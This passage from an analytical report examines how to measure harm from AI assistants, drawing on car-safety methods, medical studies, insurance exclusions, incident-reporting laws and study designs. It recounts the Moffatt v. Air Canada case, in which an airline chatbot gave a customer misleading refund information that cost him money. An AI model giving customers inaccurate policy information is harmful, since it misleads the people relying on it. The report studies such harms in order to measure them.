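Legal cases avoid some of these problems because a tribunal examines what happened to a particular person. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on which the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

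The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but argued that it was not liable for them. The tribunal disagreed and awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. It also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute if the full fare had been the only option. This is a judgement about what one person would have done in different circumstances, which statistics can rarely provide, though the tribunal only had to find it more likely than not.

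The ruling proves that a chatbot's answer cost somebody money. We can't calculate an error rate from it, because it doesn't include how many people asked the same question or how many got the same answer. It also doesn't show how often the airline's employees made this mistake. Few people would go to a tribunal over C$650, and even fewer would have kept a screenshot, as Moffatt did.

The case may not have involved a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before the release of ChatGPT. This one case could reflect very different amounts of harm, because a script may have given the same answer to everyone who asked, while a language model might have given it to only some of them.

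### What complaint data can show so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to link companies' adoption of customer-service chatbots to chargebacks or to a regulator's complaint database. The closest study of complaints, *Voice‐based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), used a natural experiment at a large telecommunications company. It found that a voice AI system persistently reduced complaints, although complaints rose when the system failed to recognise speech. The system replaced an automated telephone menu, so the study doesn't show what happens when a chatbot replaces people.

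The closest evidence on refunds comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which reports randomised trials at an online retailer. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase raised sales by up to 16.3%, and product returns and ratings did not get worse. If the chatbot had often misled buyers, returns should have risen. However, the control group had no live help before buying, so this trial also does not compare a chatbot with a person.

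The same retailer used AI to help sellers contest chargebacks, which are card payments that a bank reverses after a customer disputes them. The sellers' success rate rose by 15%. A researcher who counted only the disputes that customers won would see fewer, even if just as many customers had been cheated. Counting every dispute filed would avoid this error.

In *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints*, Ma and Deng (2026) use 2,758 yearly records of large American companies from 2009 to 2021 and find more complaints about companies with more AI innovation. But they identify innovation from patent-office data, and AI patents don't reliably indicate whether a company uses a chatbot. They also leave out financial companies, for which American complaint records are especially detailed.

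Those records belong to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator. CFPB (2023) reported that all ten of the country's largest commercial banks were using chatbots and described problems customers had with them, but it did not estimate how often the chatbots caused harm. Because all ten banks use chatbots, a researcher would have to compare banks that launched them at different times or compare large banks with smaller ones, whose customers may be quite different.

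Customers also use AI. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (2023) examines their use of language models in more than 1.1 million complaints to the CFPB between 2015 and 2024. If ChatGPT makes a complaint easier to write, complaints could rise even at banks whose service has not changed. Comparing banks in the same month would remove this increase only if it affected all of them equally. It may not, because the increase could be concentrated among people who are comfortable with chatbots, and they may be more likely to choose a bank that offers one.

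## Confounders and missing data across the cases

The table compares how researchers estimated the effect of assistance in each case. The last column gives the problem most likely to make each estimate wrong.

| Case | Unit compared | Exposure measure | Outcome | Source of the comparison | Most serious threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Cars | Times other drivers hit the car from behind | Rear-end striking crashes | Cars built without it | Cautious people may have bought it |
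| Optional car features | Cars of one model and year | Insured vehicle years | Insurance claims | Cars without the option | Buyers of options may differ |
| Tesla's Full Self-Driving | Miles with the system on or off | Miles driven | Crashes that deploy an airbag or similar restraint | Teslas driven manually, and a national average | Drivers may use it for easier miles |
| Waymo | Fleets | Miles driven | Reportable crashes and liability claims | Human drivers in the same areas | People report fewer minor crashes |
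| Breast screening in Germany | Examinations | Women screened | Cancers found | Examinations read without AI | Radiologists saw the AI's tag before choosing |
| Colonoscopy in Poland | Colonoscopies without AI | Number of colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma | The same doctors before AI arrived | The patients changed |
| Sepsis alerts | Patients with sepsis | Number of patients | Hospital deaths | Patients with slower responses, or earlier patients | Obvious cases get quick responses |
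| AI Consult in Nairobi | Clinicians | Visits | Errors found in the notes | Clinicians randomly assigned to work without it | Fuller notes look like better care |
| Coding tools | Projects | Months of activity | Warnings and complexity | Similar projects without the tool | Teams adopt tools as work speeds up |
| Customer-service assistant | Agents | Hours worked and chats | Problems resolved, satisfaction, requests for a manager | Agents still waiting for it | The outcomes miss most harms |

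Of the studies in the table, only the AI Consult study used random assignment. Its result could still be badly wrong, because random assignment doesn't correct the error if reviewers mistake fuller notes for better care. The outcome measures are also weaker outside driving. Crashes are harms in themselves, but the other studies mostly measure surrogate outcomes, apart from deaths among sepsis patients.

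### Which threats matter most in each domain

The next table ranks the threats by how much they could change an estimate. The order is a judgement, though researchers have measured the size of the error in several cases.

| Domain | Largest threat | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car features that are normally on | Who adopts | Products that change | Spillover to non-users |
| Driver assistance that people switch on | When they switch it on | Who adopts | Detection bias |
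| Driverless taxis | Detection bias | Case mix | Products that change |
| Medicine | Case mix | Detection bias | Spillover to non-users |
| Coding tools | Who adopts, and when | Spillover to non-users | Detection bias |
| Customer service | Detection bias | Case mix | Who adopts |

Drivers can't easily reserve a feature for safe roads if it is normally on, so the main worry is differences between the people who bought it and those who didn't. Crash rates can also vary a great deal between groups of cars for reasons unrelated to the feature. When PARTS checked its odometer data, it found 2.17 crashed vehicles per million miles among its small SUVs and pickups, compared with 3.46 for the whole country. Emergency braking can explain only part of that 37% difference. PARTS suggests that drivers' characteristics, the type and age of the vehicles, or errors in the data may explain the rest.

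When people can switch assistance on and off, the conditions in which they choose to use it matter more. Goodall's adjustment for road type cut Autopilot's apparent benefit from 43% to 10%. In German breast screening, adjustment instead raised the estimated gain in cancer detection from 8% to 18%. In medicine, the case mix can also change for reasons unrelated to users' choices, such as the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme.

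Detection bias can change an estimate more than any other threat in these cases. Waymo's crash rate is 68% below the human rate if researchers leave out the minor contacts that people wouldn't report, and 83% above it if they count everything. Researchers can remove much of this bias by reading the crash descriptions, but they have no similar way to account for customers who give up on a chatbot without complaining. Case mix is a smaller threat in customer service because researchers can avoid it by counting complaints across all enquiries.

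Spillover occurs when the assistance also affects people who don't have it, or when those people use a similar tool without the researchers knowing. It is worst in coding, where undetected AI use in the comparison projects could hide more than half of a real effect. In medicine, the same doctors often work both with and without AI and may carry habits from one setting to the other. Spillover matters less for emergency braking, though it also protects cars in front that don't have it.

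When a product changes during a study, the measured effect can be an average that doesn't match any version people used, even if the change doesn't create a false effect. Suppose an assistant raises errors by 10% in the first half of a study and, after an update, lowers them by 30% in the second half. The study would report a 10% reduction, which is wrong for both versions.

### Control errors in a clinic or codebase

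Quasi-induced exposure could help when researchers don't know how much work people did with an assistant. They would need to count errors that the assistant could affect and control errors that it could not, made by the same people and recorded in the same way. In a clinic where the assistant checks prescriptions, the control errors might be blood samples sent to the laboratory with the wrong label. Here are some invented counts from incident reports:

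| | Prescribing errors | Labelling errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with the assistant | 90 | 150 |
| Clinicians without it | 160 | 200 |

Clinicians with the assistant made three quarters as many labelling errors, so they probably did about three quarters as much work. At the other clinicians' rate, they would have made 120 prescribing errors. They made 90, a reduction of 25%. The odds ratio gives the same result:

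(90 ÷ 150) / (160 ÷ 200) = 0.75

Clinics usually know how many visits they had, but dividing errors by control errors also adjusts for differences in reporting. If staff in one group report only half of their errors, both of that group's counts fall by half and the ratio stays the same. Dividing errors by visits would make that group look twice as safe.

The method fails if the assistant shifts attention between the two kinds of error. Suppose it prevents no prescribing errors, so the clinicians who have it make all 120. They now read its warnings at the moment when they used to check the label, and their labelling errors rise from 150 to 200. The calculation becomes:

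(120 ÷ 200) / (160 ÷ 200) = 0.75

The estimate is still a 25% reduction, but the assistant has prevented no errors and has caused 50 labelling errors. The bias can also hide a benefit. If the assistant saves clinicians time, they spend that time checking labels, and both kinds of error fall by a quarter, then the ratio doesn't change and the estimated effect is zero.

PARTS used odometer readings to test for this problem in cars. A group of clinics could similarly audit a sample of visits and count labelling errors per visit. The group could also choose control errors that are less likely to compete for the clinician's attention, such as mistakes by the laboratory's own staff. However, these errors are a weaker measure of how much work the clinician did.

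Researchers studying only the most serious harms can still use all the control errors. PARTS compares serious striking crashes with control crashes of every severity, because the control crashes only have to represent exposure. A clinic could likewise compare dangerous prescriptions with all labelling errors, which would keep the control count large.

In a codebase, the control errors could be flaws in code that nobody has edited since before the assistant arrived. The assistant can't have introduced these flaws, so the number found each month partly reflects how hard people are searching. Researchers could divide the number of flaws found in new code by the number found in old code, then compare this ratio with that of projects without the assistant. If better search tools quadrupled discoveries in both old and new code, the ratio wouldn't change. But old code gradually runs out of easy-to-find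 flaws, and a search tool may work better on one kind of code than the other.

The approach suits narrow assistants best, because an agent that can write, test and configure a whole program could have affected almost any error.

### How many visits a rare harm takes

Control errors can replace a missing measure of exposure, but they can't make up for too few harms. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of visits needed in each group:

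visits per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of visits that end in harm without the assistant, and p₂ is the share with it. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

If a harm occurs once in 10,000 visits and the assistant reduces it by 20%, p₁ is 0.0001 and p₂ is 0.00008:

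7.84 × 0.00018 ÷ 0.0000000004 ≈ 3.5 million

The study therefore needs about 3.5 million visits per group. Researchers would expect roughly 350 harms without the assistant and 280 with it. If the harm were ten times as rare, it would take ten times as many visits to observe the same number.

The number of visits needed depends even more on the size of the effect. Detecting a 50% reduction takes about 470,000 visits per group, while detecting a 10% reduction takes about 15 million. If clinicians consult the assistant in only half of their visits, a 20% effect of use becomes roughly a 10% effect of access, so a study of access has to be four times as large.

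Penda's first study covered almost 40,000 visits in 11 weeks. At that rate, Penda would need about 38 years to reach the 7 million visits required for both groups, but it changed the tool's speed and prompts within weeks. Only a study that pools visits from many providers could collect enough before the product changes, and it would need a record of which version was used in each visit.

### When near misses can stand in for harm

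A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as a dangerous prescription that a pharmacist stops. Near misses are more common than serious harm, so studies that count them can be much smaller. If clinicians write a dangerous prescription in one visit out of 100, researchers could detect a 20% reduction with about 35,000 visits per group.

The result applies to actual harm only if the assistant doesn't change the chance that a dangerous prescription reaches a patient:

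harms = dangerous prescriptions × share that nobody stops

Suppose pharmacists normally miss 1 in 100 dangerous prescriptions. An assistant then cuts the number of dangerous prescriptions by 20%, but pharmacists become less careful because they know software has already checked each prescription, and they now miss 1.5 in 100. The number of harms changes by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, a 20% increase even though there are fewer dangerous prescriptions.

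Near misses are a good substitute for harms when the two have the same causes, later safeguards work as well as they did before the assistant was introduced, and staff record near misses equally well with and without it. Even closely related events can respond differently to the same safety measure. Automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes with minor injuries by 57%, but those with serious or fatal injuries by only 42%.

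Researchers can use past records to check whether clinics with more near misses also have more harm. Finding out whether the assistant has changed that relationship is much harder, because it would take nearly as many cases of harm as the direct study of harm that near misses were meant to replace. Near misses are more useful for spotting a problem early than for proving that a tool has made patients safer.

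Near-miss counts also depend on how people report them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and discusses near-miss reporting, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Engineers can learn a great deal from voluntary reports about how things go wrong, but a rising count may only mean that staff have become more willing to report.

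### What cars have and AI assistants mostly lack

Studies of cars can draw on records of which version of a feature each car had, how far it travelled, what harm occurred and what insurers paid, but studies of AI assistants seldom have equivalents of all four.

Researchers can use a car's identification number to look up the carmaker's list of its equipment. An AI assistant's version is harder to define, because the supplier can change the underlying model while the hospital changes the instructions or the way warnings appear on the screen. A useful record would have to include the model, the instructions and the warning display, with the dates of any changes.

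An odometer gives a car's total mileage without recording where anyone went. PARTS tested how accurately a car's mileage on a given date could be estimated from readings taken before and after. The error was generally less than 500 miles, or under 5% of a typical year's driving, even when the readings were two years apart. PARTS concludes that some kinds of safety analysis need only annual or monthly totals, not sensitive records of individual trips.

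For a clinical assistant, the equivalent of mileage could be monthly counts of the visits in which it was available and the visits in which clinicians consulted it. These counts wouldn't need to include anything patients said. Choosing the unit is harder than for cars, because one "use" of an AI model may be a one-line question or a week of programming. Visits, prescriptions or accepted code changes would be easier to relate to harm than messages. But just as an odometer doesn't record the type of road, a total wouldn't show whether people used the tool in easy or difficult cases.

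AI assistants do have one potential advantage, because a supplier that runs an assistant on its own servers can log every request. Carmakers' equipment lists don't show whether a feature was on at the time of a crash.

Police reports also describe harm in a fairly standard way, with five levels of injury from none to fatal. Even so, MITRE had to translate the forms of 16 American states into common terms. For example, some states recorded the point of impact as a position on a clock face, and others used phrases such as "right rear bumper". Wrong advice from an AI assistant might appear in a patient's file, a complaint or a court case, with no shared scale of severity.

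### Insurance for AI losses

Claims involving AI can fall under many types of policy, so they are harder to pool than the car claims HLDI collects, and nobody can add them up unless insurers mark them as AI-related. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that a failure of logistics software might fall under cyber or property insurance, while a privacy case about biometric technology might involve cyber, professional or general liability insurance.

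Many policies don't mention AI and may therefore cover it by default, but insurers have begun to limit this "silent cover". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the broadest removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work.

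The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big I, an association of insurance agents. That definition would plainly include AI Consult and coding agents, but it is less clear whether it includes a program that only gives patients a risk score.

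Some insurers have written their own exclusions. In 2025 Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog, describes wording from Hamilton that names ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples. The trend extends to Australia, where Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing AI exclusions to using them.

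Nobody seems to know how common the exclusions are. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, ISO's parent company, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them.

Some insurers cover AI explicitly, but Fenwick, another law firm, describes exclusions as more common. It compares this to cyber insurance, where insurers first excluded losses they had been covering by default and later sold separate policies. Separate AI policies could eventually provide good data, because an insurer can ask each customer which systems it uses and how much it uses them. But the companies that buy these policies may be more careful than other companies, or may face greater risks.

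Exclusions could also make claims data misleading. Suppose AI causes 100 losses a year and policies exclude 40% of them, leaving 60 paid claims. If losses then rise to 150 and policies exclude 60% of them, insurers still pay 60 claims, even though losses have risen by half.

Lawsuit counts have similar problems. Insurance Journal cites a study by Gallagher, an insurance broker, in which AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025. AI use also grew over those years, so the increase doesn't show that the technology became more dangerous. Patent and copyright cases made up 23% of the lawsuits. "Personal injury" cases made up another 10%, but this category covers matters such as privacy violations and misuse of personal data, not physical injuries.

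### Whether incident-reporting laws require usage data

California, New York and the European Union have written rules for reporting serious AI incidents. None of the reporting lists in the table includes the system's total usage.

| Rules | Contents of an incident report | Total use required in the report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Date, why the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | No |
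| New York | The same four items | No |
| EU draft form for high-risk systems | Dates, type of harm, software version, estimated users affected, causes and response | No |
| EU code for the most advanced general-purpose models | Nine items, including the model, the harm, the causes and any related near misses | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) normally requires developers of the largest AI models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The report must state whether the incident involved the developer's own use of the model ("internal use"), but need not state how much the developer used it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours.

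California's law would provide little data on everyday harm even if it required usage totals. It covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition would generally exclude a wrong prescription that killed one patient. California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records laws, so outside researchers can't count them directly. California's first annual report on these incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later.

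The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which include some used in employment and access to essential services, come closer to what researchers need. The European Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has fields for the software version and the estimated number of users affected. But the number affected in one incident doesn't show what share of the system's users were affected, since 1,000 people could be all of them or one in ten thousand.

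The Commission had expected this reporting to begin in August 2026. But in July 2026, the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). This will probably delay many of the incident reports, because the postponed rules include those that define a high-risk system.

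The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a voluntary code that companies can follow to meet their legal duties for the most advanced general-purpose models. Of the four sets of rules, only this one lists near misses, and only if the company's monitoring finds a pattern connected to the incident. In November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents with these models, which follows the code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

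Even if no incidents occurred, a usage total would help distinguish a safe system from one that hardly anyone uses. When a harm has not happened in *n* uses, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. No incidents in 10 million uses would suggest a rate below 1 in 3.3 million, provided that companies had noticed and reported every incident.

### Randomising the rollout

Many organisations can't give everyone a new tool at once, so they must choose who gets it first. If they draw lots, the people or clinics still waiting form a fair comparison group, and everyone gets the tool in the end. The customer-service company studied in *Generative AI at Work* had few training places and let managers fill them. A lottery would have taken little extra effort and removed the need to show that managers hadn't favoured agents who were about to improve.

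A lottery's drawbacks are mainly practical. It may put a clinic with poor internet access first and a clinic that urgently needs help last. Staff still waiting for the tool may also use a chatbot on their own, and some METR participants refused to work without AI. The comparison ends once everybody has the tool, but researchers could still follow visits from the waiting period for years and count any resulting malpractice claims.

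A study can reduce spillover by giving the tool to whole hospitals at a time, but it then needs more patients. Suppose each hospital contributes 100,000 visits, and the standard deviation of the hospitals' underlying harm rates is 30% of the average. The number of visits needed to detect the 20% reduction rises from 3.5 million per group to about 6.5 million, or 65 hospitals. Comparing each hospital with its own earlier record would recover some of the lost precision.

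### Keeping logs of ordinary cases

Companies that follow the EU code keep incident records for at least five years, but the code warns that relevant information may be lost or overwritten before a company learns of an incident. Incident files alone also can't be used to calculate an incident rate, because they leave out cases in which nothing went wrong.

Keeping every conversation would be expensive and intrusive. Epidemiologists often avoid this kind of problem with a case-control study, which compares all the harmful cases with a random sample of the others. Suppose clinicians used an assistant in 40% of the visits that led to harm and in 50% of randomly chosen harmless visits:

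odds ratio = (0.4 ÷ 0.6) / (0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0.67

Harm was therefore about a third less common with the assistant, before any adjustment for confounders. Sampling four harmless visits for each harmful one gives the estimate roughly 80% of the statistical information it would have with all the harmless visits. For the roughly 630 harms in the sample-size example, researchers would need detailed records of about 3,150 visits instead of 7 million.

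A clinic may not learn of a harm for months, so it would need to keep a short entry for every visit, with the date, the AI's version, and whether the clinician saw and followed the advice. It could delete most of the conversation text sooner, but would then lose the conversations behind harms discovered later.

Clinics may also object that logs can be used against them in court, for example if they show that a doctor dismissed a correct warning. Laws could protect records that clinics share for safety research, as California and New York protect incident reports from public disclosure. This would encourage clinics to share data but could also make it harder for injured patients to find out what happened.

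### Linking data through a third party

Companies may refuse to publish usage totals because competitors could use them to estimate sales. PARTS's *Partnering to Advance Traffic Safety* describes how carmakers dealt with a similar problem. Each carmaker sends its data to MITRE, which returns combined results to everyone and a private benchmark to each carmaker. The government sees only the combined results. MITRE also replaces vehicle identification numbers with codes that stay the same across datasets, so it can link a car's equipment, mileage and crashes.

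An AI version could link suppliers' usage records to hospital or insurance records. The privacy risk would be greater, because a patient's history is more sensitive than a car's, and a rare injury at a small clinic could identify someone even without a name. The third party might have to combine data from small clinics or withhold some results.

Protecting companies' anonymity makes the data less useful. PARTS included a vehicle class only if at least three carmakers supplied models in it, and it used broader groups of model years for pedestrian braking and lane systems partly to keep carmakers anonymous. If two suppliers dominated the market for a type of AI assistant, a three-company rule would block publication of any results. Even with published results, a hospital can't use anonymous averages to choose the safer product.

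Linking records takes time and loses data. PARTS took four years to publish its first study. In its mileage study, only 44% of the crashed vehicles had usable odometer data. If severe crashes were more likely than minor ones to stop a car from sending later readings, the missing vehicles could bias the results.

Joining PARTS is voluntary, and Tesla isn't among its 11 carmakers. A voluntary partnership for AI assistants could likewise miss the companies whose safety claims most need checking. A law could require every large supplier to give the third party a confidential usage total for each version.
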